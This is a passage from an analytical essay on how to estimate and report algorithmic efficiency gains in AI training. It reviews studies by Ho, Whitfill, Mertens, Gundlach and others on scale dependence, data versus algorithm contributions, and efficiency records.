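L is the model's prediction error, and E is the part of it that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since the start. Without the two exponentials, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which the error falls as N and D grow. The exponentials let the error fall over time even when N and D stay the same. As in the simpler formula, the pace is a ratio, here β_year/β, and a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying the amount of text by e^(β_year/β).

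Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report that this estimate implies a cumulative 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Growth in compute and data still accounted for most of the improvement in performance, between 60 and 95%.

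The newer models in this dataset are usually also bigger, so it is hard to separate the effects of time and scale in the regression. Ho and colleagues tried dozens of formulas and got a wide range of estimates. In his review, Ho uses updated data and gives a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The formula assumes that everyone who trains a model in the same year has equally good methods, but companies' methods differ, and their quality affects how much data each company chooses to use. Suppose one company's methods are so good that it can lead with a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs an enormous one to keep up. Their models score about the same, so in the regression the extra data seems to have had almost no effect. This makes the estimate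 of β too small and the estimated pace of progress too high. If the companies with the best methods also have the biggest datasets, the estimated pace is too low instead.

The error can be large in either direction. Whitfill simulated a true pace of 45% a year. The regression gave 93% when better methods tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), and 16.5% when they tended to be used with larger ones (+0.5).

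The actual estimate may also overstate the pace of progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data and hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the regression on the 231 models gave about 0.04. As a first approximation, this difference would mean the pace is overstated by a factor of nine. If the whole estimate were off by that much, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

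In a plain-language summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill calls this weak evidence. The experiments and the regression differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

### Why recent estimates differ so much

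Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest well-known estimate. It applies the line method to language models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Scher drew a line for each of several capability levels. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of which lines to trust gives about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

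"Catch-up" in the title means the fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that somebody has already reached, which is also what an efficiency record measures. This fall includes the advantage latecomers get from existing models, which can generate training data for them.

A single model can badly distort these lines. One of Scher's capability levels gives a pace of about 30,000-fold a year. In an example from Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244-million-fold, in a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed.

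Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a regression instead, on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They dropped the assumption that Whitfill had criticised, by giving each major developer a term of its own:

log-odds of score = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The methods shared across the field became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, as measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The calculation uses the log-odds of each score, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.692 higher for models from the last of three periods than for models from the first. That gain is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789),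 or 7.5, times as much compute. Measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year.

This yearly pace is uncertain. Models from the middle period, which ended in June 2024, already had an advantage of 0.702, so the regression shows no shared progress after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold and not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

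The differences between developers were much larger than the progress they shared. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even among a single developer's models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. If these figures are even roughly right, the assumption that all developers have equally good methods in a given year is badly wrong.

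The spread also helps explain how careful people can arrive at both 3.5-fold and 60-fold. The regression measures how much the typical model improved, while a line through the models that needed the least compute follows the extremes. When two models from the same company can differ 41-fold, the least compute needed to reach a given level will tend to fall simply because companies keep releasing more models, even if the typical method stays the same. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, starting from January 2023, the least compute that any major developer needed for a score of 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold, but the drop was almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

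Each efficiency record of the kind that Hernandez and Brown proposed shows what somebody managed to do, but a series of these records exaggerates how quickly the field as a whole is improving.

At the top of the benchmark, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, but a 7.5-fold gain is small beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute.

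### Why the answer is still so uncertain

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study by Ho and colleagues, puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare old and new models. Its main method gives a sixfold improvement in efficiency per year. A check using individual pairs of models gives about tenfold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The main method depends on knowing how capability grows with compute when the training method stays the same, and the team had only 12 suitable models for estimating this, all from Meta's Llama series.

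The table converts each of the main estimates into the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls in a year.

| Estimate | Models | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Line | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | Regression | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Regression | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
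| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models | Fitted model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | Regression | About 3.5-fold | None given |

In his review, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says he might guess differently on another day. His guess includes gains from post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. He thinks several-fold a year is credible because different approaches keep producing similar estimates and individual comparisons support them. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, an older and easier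 version of MMLU-Pro, which implies a gain of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year.

Ho attributes the uncertainty mainly to a lack of good data. Such a study needs each model's release date, a measure of its capability and its training compute, which is often unknown. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out the compute from each network's design and training schedule, because most papers did not report it. Mertens and colleagues collected the amounts of training text by hand. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, they used an outside website's guesses, though their main conclusions held up without them.

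Even Epoch AI's best compute estimates allow for a threefold error. When someone compares two models released a year apart, that error is as large as the yearly progress that several of these studies found. Published compute figures would remove it, which is strong support for a norm of reporting them.

Publishing results for several sizes of model trained by the same method would help even more, because it would show directly how performance grows with compute when the method stays fixed. Whitfill suspects the regressions get this relationship wrong, and so recommends experiments. Results from a family of models trained by the same method would come close to such an experiment.

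Some problems would remain even with better reporting of compute. Once most new models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it is no longer useful for comparing them, and older models often have no scores on its replacement. Companies can also train specifically for a test, which lowers the compute needed to reach a given score on it without an equal improvement elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this when they repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark. The shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread within a developer rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had concentrated on maths.

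Companies know how much compute they spend on post-training but rarely publish the figure, so fuller reporting could partly close this gap. But reasoning models also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question, and training compute figures don't include that. Mertens and colleagues left ten such models out of their main analysis for this reason.

Forecasters already rely on these numbers, as Hernandez and Brown hoped. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress speed up by itself, without more chips or human researchers. Progress did so in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the true pace of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Tadepalli's central value, based mainly on the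 compute needed to run models, has the required compute halving every nine months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) assumes that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months.

### Better algorithms or better data?

All these estimates define algorithmic progress as the improvement that remains after accounting for compute, and often for the quantity of data, so it can include better data as well as better algorithms. Ho became suspicious of this remainder when he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Tenfold progress a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different.

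Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of the remainder comes from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 also had huge amounts of artificially generated maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites how much AI companies spend on data, with two labelling firms each earning around a billion dollars a year. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and Millidge describes it as "theoretically just vibes".

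Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), agrees that data matters a great deal but doubts that it can explain the eight-month halving time. That estimate is based on how well models predict the text in fixed collections, which better training data improves only slightly. Data aimed at knowledge and reasoning should have a much larger effect on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. Byrnes prefers Gundlach and colleagues' explanation for the eight-month figure, that a few innovations gave larger gains as models grew. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

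Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, fuller use of the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his view can fit the total, and a different split would fit equally well.

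A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as evidence of large gains without specially targeted data. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times more text from books. Published results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has trained the other models on Gopher's data.

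Millidge had proposed training old and new designs on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han ran a version of this experiment in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose seven public training recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every stage between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on all the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and covered both the model's design and how to train it. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

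At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing only the 2019 data with 2025 data cut the compute needed to match the old score 12-fold. Changing only the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But fully independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, and the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Either the improvements overlap considerably or the measurements are noisy.

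Patel and Han's results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the 2019 dataset of web pages, probably because the benchmarks include few questions about such material. It might have done better on a programming test. Patel and Han add that small models may gain more than large ones from carefully chosen data, and that many design improvements matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Their experiment is better evidence than comparisons of finished models, but it supports the "mostly data" conclusion only for small models on this kind of test.

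Some improvements can't be clearly classified as either algorithms or data. A program that filters web pages is an algorithm, but its output is data. Another commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar point about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the problems and the training method are useless without each other.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also raises an accounting problem. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If BERT's own training is included, DistilBERT took slightly more compute than BERT.

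To let readers separate these effects, a paper would need to add the following to the compute figures and learning curves described earlier:

1. Results for four combinations at the same compute: the old method on the old data, the old method on the new data, the new method on the old data, and both new together. The last result shows whether the gains overlap.
2. The exact version of each dataset, how the researchers filtered and mixed it, and how many times the model went through it.
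3. Any models that generated or selected training data, with the compute used to train and run them.
4. Scores on predicting a fixed collection of text as well as on benchmarks, because better data affects the two so differently.
5. The compute and data used in post-training, listed separately.

A company that keeps its dataset secret could still test its new method on a public one. The extra runs need not cost much, since a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about seven hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, at 40% of its top speed. It is less clear whether a comparison that small still holds for a model trained with a million times more compute.

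## Is an efficiency gain the same at every scale?

Papers usually report an efficiency gain as one number, such as the 44-fold figure from Hernandez and Brown. Applying that number to a much larger or smaller training run assumes that the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. That assumption can be badly wrong, which is the most serious technical objection to publishing a single number.

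A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function, f(C), of the compute C used to train the baseline. Training the new method with C/f(C) gives the same performance as training the baseline with C. If f(C) is 4 at C = 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the baseline.

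Whether f changes with C depends on the two methods' scaling laws. Reducible loss is the part of a model's prediction error above the minimum that any model could reach. It usually falls as a power of compute, so its graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

If two methods have the same scaling exponent, their lines on a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute are parallel, so the efficiency gain is constant. Suppose reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−0.08 for both methods, and the new method's loss is always 5% lower. The old method needs (1/0.95)^(1/0.08), or about 1.9, times as much compute to match the new method's loss, whether the new method's budget is 10¹⁸ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

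With different exponents, the gap widens or narrows. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^−0.08 for the old method and C^−0.10 for the new one, and the two are equal at some budget C₀. For the new method at C/f to match the old one at C:

(C / (f · C₀))^0.10 = (C / C₀)^0.08

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (C / C₀)^(1 − 0.08/0.10) = (C / C₀)^0.2

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the old method's exponent at 0.085 instead of 0.08.

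| Compute spent on the old method | Gain, old exponent 0.08 | Gain, old exponent 0.085 |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ ÷ 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C₀ | 1 | 1 |
| C₀ × 100,000 | 10 | 5.6 |
| C₀ × 10 billion | 100 | 32 |

A team that tested the new method at C₀ would find no gain, and a team with a much smaller budget would need ten times more compute with it to get the same result. Such projections are also fragile. In the last column, a change of 0.005 in one exponent, which would be hard to detect in a small experiment, nearly halves the gain at 100,000 times C₀.

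### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that the regression on 231 language models implied for 2012 to 2023. The latest version of their paper begins with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time. They trained a small Transformer, replaced a modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

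Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. One of the larger gains, 1.87-fold, came from normalising before each layer instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The separate gains also didn't multiply. Together, the changes studied, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the old and new Transformers were each a package of parts that worked well together, so undoing one part reduced efficiency by more than that part's share of the total gain. Multiplying the gains from separate papers is likely to overestimate the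 total in the same way.

A 7.9-fold gain is far below 22,000-fold, so the team next trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards. The team subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each budget. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the Transformers.

By the same calculation as in the worked example, these exponents make f grow roughly as C^0.28, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about seven. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times more efficient at 2.5. Extending the lines to 2017 training budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold, fairly close to the 60-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes to the Transformer.

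By contrast, a "retro" Transformer, with four components put back to their early forms, had almost the same scaling exponent as the modern one. A single number would therefore have fairly described the efficiency gain from these post-2017 changes.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent improvement, a correction to how developers divided compute between bigger models and more training text. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most extra compute to make models bigger. With ten times more compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times bigger and the dataset only 1.9 times bigger. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that the two should grow about equally. Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because they worked with small models, where the mistake makes little difference. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching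 to the Chinchilla rule saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴.

### The 3,360-fold total

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the typical budget of a notable 2023 model and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. That last figure includes a factor of 2, taken from other researchers' studies, for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text.

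Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300, so their share is log(1,300)/log(3,360), or 88%. This share is less informative than it looks, because even a large error in a factor barely changes it. If the LSTM-to-Transformer factor were a tenth as large, the total would fall to about 340-fold, but the share would still be 84%.

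An earlier version of the paper put the total for the same period at 6,930-fold, and the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still gives that figure. The earlier version also gave 21,400-fold for a period running to 2025. Nearly all of the drop from 6,930 to 3,360 comes from the LSTM-to-Transformer factor, which was 725 before the revision. The largest LSTM in the earlier version had 11.2 million parameters. In their sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues get totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

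So the experiments are decent evidence that the gain grows with compute, but they are a poor guide to how large it has become. It also means little that the total comes within a factor of seven of 22,000, because the range is wide enough to include 22,000 and Whitfill's objection gives reason to think that figure was far too high.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version's figures to show what would have happened if training runs had stopped growing. With actual compute growth, efficiency relative to the LSTM doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers. A university group that can only afford small runs has therefore gained much less from the same inventions than a large company.

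### The pace depends on the baseline

When an efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured pace of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way and each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but by 0% relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text. The second figure is 0% because each model is always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer of its time.

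Both figures are correct. In the worked example, the gain over the old method grows as compute to the power of 0.2. The compute used for notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.2 is 1.33, so the gain would grow by a third every year even with no new methods. The holder of an efficiency record could therefore report steady algorithmic progress by training ever larger versions of the same model, for as long as the old baseline stayed in use.

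The 0% assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give the same twofold gain at every scale, which Forethought disputes. It cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers, the gain keeps growing with scale. The two estimates are far apart, but if either is roughly right, the series would also show some progress against dense Transformers. The rate of progress would still differ between the two baselines.

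It is less certain how much this effect distorts the published estimates of the pace. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a regression should be able to avoid the problem, because the dataset includes models of different sizes from different years. If newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute, the regression should find no progress. But time and scale are too hard to separate in the data for this to work. Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, accepts in his review for Epoch AI that regressions like his tend to assume that gains don't vary with scale, and that the line method has too few good data points to detect any variation.

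### How far to trust the curves

Ho's main criticism is that the projections extend too far beyond the data. In the earlier version, the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the projections went as far as 10²³, which he called "heroically extrapolating". Doubling the size of the LSTMs does not narrow that gap by much. The way the efficiency gain depends on scale might also change with scale, so lines that diverge for small models could run parallel for large ones. Ho understood from Gundlach that the team had been short of compute.

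The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Their results are sensitive to the setup. In the earlier version, turning off dropout, a standard precaution against memorising the training data, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the slope, and that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

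In reply, they point out that they gave every type of network the same amount of tuning, and that one-layer LSTMs beat two-layer ones at both the smallest and largest sizes they tried. Their Transformer exponent also agrees with other teams' results, which range from 0.092 to 0.106 in the most comparable study. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so nobody can say whether the LSTM exponent of 0.067 is typical.

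Research on speech provides some independent support. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the Transformers improved faster with size and would eventually overtake them. With these exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about three, compared with seven for text. This makes it more likely that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but it also suggests that the size of the advantage varies by task.

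The result applies only to the LSTMs of that period. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches lower training loss than Transformers at the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues excluded such designs because they wanted to know what people gained by abandoning the networks they had in 2017. Whether Transformers are more efficient than LSTMs could therefore depend on which LSTM is meant.

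Another commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the study tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and listed many from recent Chinese models. A co-author replied that these fall outside the study period, which ends in 2023. That answers the objection to the historical total, but doesn't show how much of the progress since then depends on scale. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

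Until recently, most researchers thought that a design change shifts the scaling line without changing its slope. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, provide newer evidence against this, from much larger runs. They made Transformers deeper partway through training and compared them with standard ones. The efficiency gain was 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. They also trained a model with eight times the compute of any run used to fit their curve, and its loss matched the prediction. Extrapolating eightfold is much easier than extrapolating 100,000-fold, but it does test the curve, and the LSTM study has no comparable test at the scales that matter.

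### What to publish instead of one number

Economists and forecasters still tend to want a single figure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. They add in a footnote that a fuller account would allow for scale dependence. Their figure can be correct for its stated target, models about as good as GPT-2, but it is not a valid multiplier for the budget of a 2026 model.

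A report needs measurements at several scales to be useful at others. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. The team trains models of several sizes with both the new method and the baseline, and plots final loss against compute for each method. For each size, they estimate how much compute the baseline would need to reach the new method's loss by drawing straight lines between the measured points. This gives a separate efficiency gain for each model size.

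Listing the gain at each scale sometimes shows that one number would have been enough. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a design called NESTOR with a mixture-of-experts Transformer. The two designs' fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the gain stays between 1.13-fold and 1.29-fold over four scales with no trend. Readers can safely treat the gain as constant over the range tested, but only because it was measured at all four scales. The gain does depend on how much text the model reads at once, so the report has to include that too.

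Papers should name and fully describe the baseline, and the same team should train and tune it at every size. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for how each design's settings should change with scale, because bad settings at large sizes can make a constant gain look as if it varies with scale. The choice of baseline also affects the size of the gain. One of their models used about 20 times less compute to match the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, on a set of benchmarks. Against a standard Transformer that they trained themselves, the same model's gain, measured by loss, was 1.8-fold. Both figures are accurate, but the larger one includes six years of improvements made by other people.

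The answer can also change with the assumed loss floor and with which method's compute budget the gain is stated at. Subtracting a different floor from every loss alters the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9, and estimates from comparable datasets range from about 1.7 to 2.0. Chen and colleagues state the gain at the standard Transformer's budget, while *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* states it at the new method's. In the worked example, f is 10 when the old method uses 100,000 times C₀. If the new method uses 100,000 times C₀ instead, the old one needs about 18 times as much compute to match it.

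Finally, the report should distinguish measured gains from forecasts. Chen and colleagues report a 1.8-fold gain for an existing model and forecast a 2.7-fold gain for one with about 8,000 times more compute.

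## Are the most efficient models the best ones to scale up?

Hernandez and Brown expected efficiency records to help laboratories choose what to train next. They write that efficient models on benchmarks of interest are "promising candidates for scaling up and potentially ...". OpenAI's post says the same of models that hold efficiency records on "meaningful capabilities". Neither source claims that a record holder will perform best when trained with more compute.

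The argument for scaling up the most efficient models rests on learning curves. In Hernandez and Brown's plot, GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of training compute, as was ResNet-50 compared with VGG-11. They say that the more accurate network "dominates" the other. If a method is ahead over the whole measured range, the natural guess is that it will stay ahead with slightly more compute. That guess is wrong if the curves cross beyond the measured range, which happens when the compute-equivalent gain falls below one.

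A record is weaker evidence than dominance because it compares the curves at only one score. Scaling up also usually means training a bigger network, because a network of fixed size eventually stops improving. The more efficient model therefore has to keep its lead both when it is trained for longer and when it is made larger.

### Crossings in the 2020 data

Hernandez and Brown's results contain several crossings. The table shows how much compute each network needed to match AlexNet, and its final accuracy. For some networks they report top-5 accuracy, and for others top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures the model gets right on its first guess. Top-1 is the harder measure, so the two columns can't be compared.

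| Network | Compute to match AlexNet (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Final top-5 accuracy | Final top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 368 | 86.8% | |
| AlexNet | 266 | 79.0% | |
| ResNet-50 | 119 | 92.8% | |
| SqueezeNet | 73 | 80.6% | |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 88.0% | |
| MobileNet | 24 | | 71.0% |
| MobileNet v2 | 20 | | 68.5% |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5× width) | 15 | | 69.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 13 | | 64.6% |

VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 both needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its level, but VGG-11's final score was almost eight points higher than AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown give no final score for Wide ResNet-50, but it is a wider version of ResNet-50, which had the best top-5 score in the table. SqueezeNet needed about 40% less compute than ResNet-50 to match AlexNet, but its final score was 12 points lower than ResNet-50's. Among the four networks with top-1 scores, the one that needed the least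 compute to reach AlexNet's level had the lowest final accuracy, and the one that needed the most had the highest. ShuffleNet took the efficiency record from MobileNet in 2017, although its final score was lower.

ResNet-50 fits the claim least well. ResNets won the ImageNet contest in 2015, and nearly every large network, including the Transformer, now uses their main idea of connections that let information skip past a layer. Yet no ResNet ever held the efficiency record for AlexNet-level accuracy. Anyone using that record to choose a design in 2016 would have picked GoogLeNet.

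Much of this comes from size, though. A small network reaches an easy target with little compute but then runs out of capacity, while a large one uses more compute than the target requires. Hernandez and Brown got a 2.1-fold saving by shrinking ResNet-50. That lowers its total from 119 to about 56, just below GoogLeNet's 61, so a ResNet of the right size would have taken the record. However, they shrank it with a rule that Tan and Le published only in 2019. The useful comparison for scaling is between families of networks, each at its best size for the compute budget, because one network's record at one easy target can be misleading about its family.

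The models that set efficiency records had mixed success afterward. GoogLeNet won the ImageNet contest in 2014 with the same design that set the efficiency record, so the record came too late to predict the win. The Transformer likewise set top translation scores in the paper that introduced it, and then became the basis of far larger language models. MobileNet and the two ShuffleNets were efficient because they were designed for phones, and none of them led ImageNet.

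EfficientNet is the closest match to the prediction. Tan and Le enlarged b0 step by step to b7, which reached 84.3% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time. Their scaling rule increases depth, width and image resolution together. Hernandez and Brown note that it can be at least five times more efficient than simpler scaling methods. A laboratory that had b0 and its results but not the rule could have lost much of the advantage when scaling the model up.

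### How well small runs predict large ones

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested the same idea more directly on language models in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tried many published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase, and most made no meaningful difference. Some gains disappear when another team tries the method, before anyone has scaled it up.

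Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the best one changed with scale. Researchers can therefore choose the wrong design for a large training run even if all their comparisons of small models were accurate.

Small models still predict which option will be better at larger scale much more often than chance, at least for choosing data. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 25 different datasets. For any two datasets, the one that gave the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at one billion about 80% of the time. Fitting scaling laws to several small sizes did not beat this simple ranking for the same compute. An 80% success rate is good enough for making a shortlist. But the one-billion-parameter models were only about seven times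 larger than the small ones, and a company planning a very large run has to extrapolate much further.

### Muon's first steps

Comparing optimizers is a cleaner test than comparing network designs, because researchers can change the optimizer while keeping the network and the data the same. AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient (how a small change in that parameter would affect the error) and of the gradient's square. It moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

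AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to large matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. Any matrix M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe directions and Σ lists how strongly M acts along each of them. Muon takes the running average of the gradients as M and replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction gets the same strength. If the averaged gradient were a two-by-two matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update would have 1 and 1 on the diagonal. A direction that the gradient had barely touched now changes as much as the dominant one.

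Muon came out of a speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed target as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it improved sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of text, by more than 30%. They also report that it improved the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, by a factor of 1.35. This was the kind of small-budget efficiency record that Hernandez and Brown wanted people to notice.

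Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, noticed Muon. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, its 2025 report, describes the two changes Muon needed before it could be scaled up, which were adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates for each matrix. With both changes, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters.

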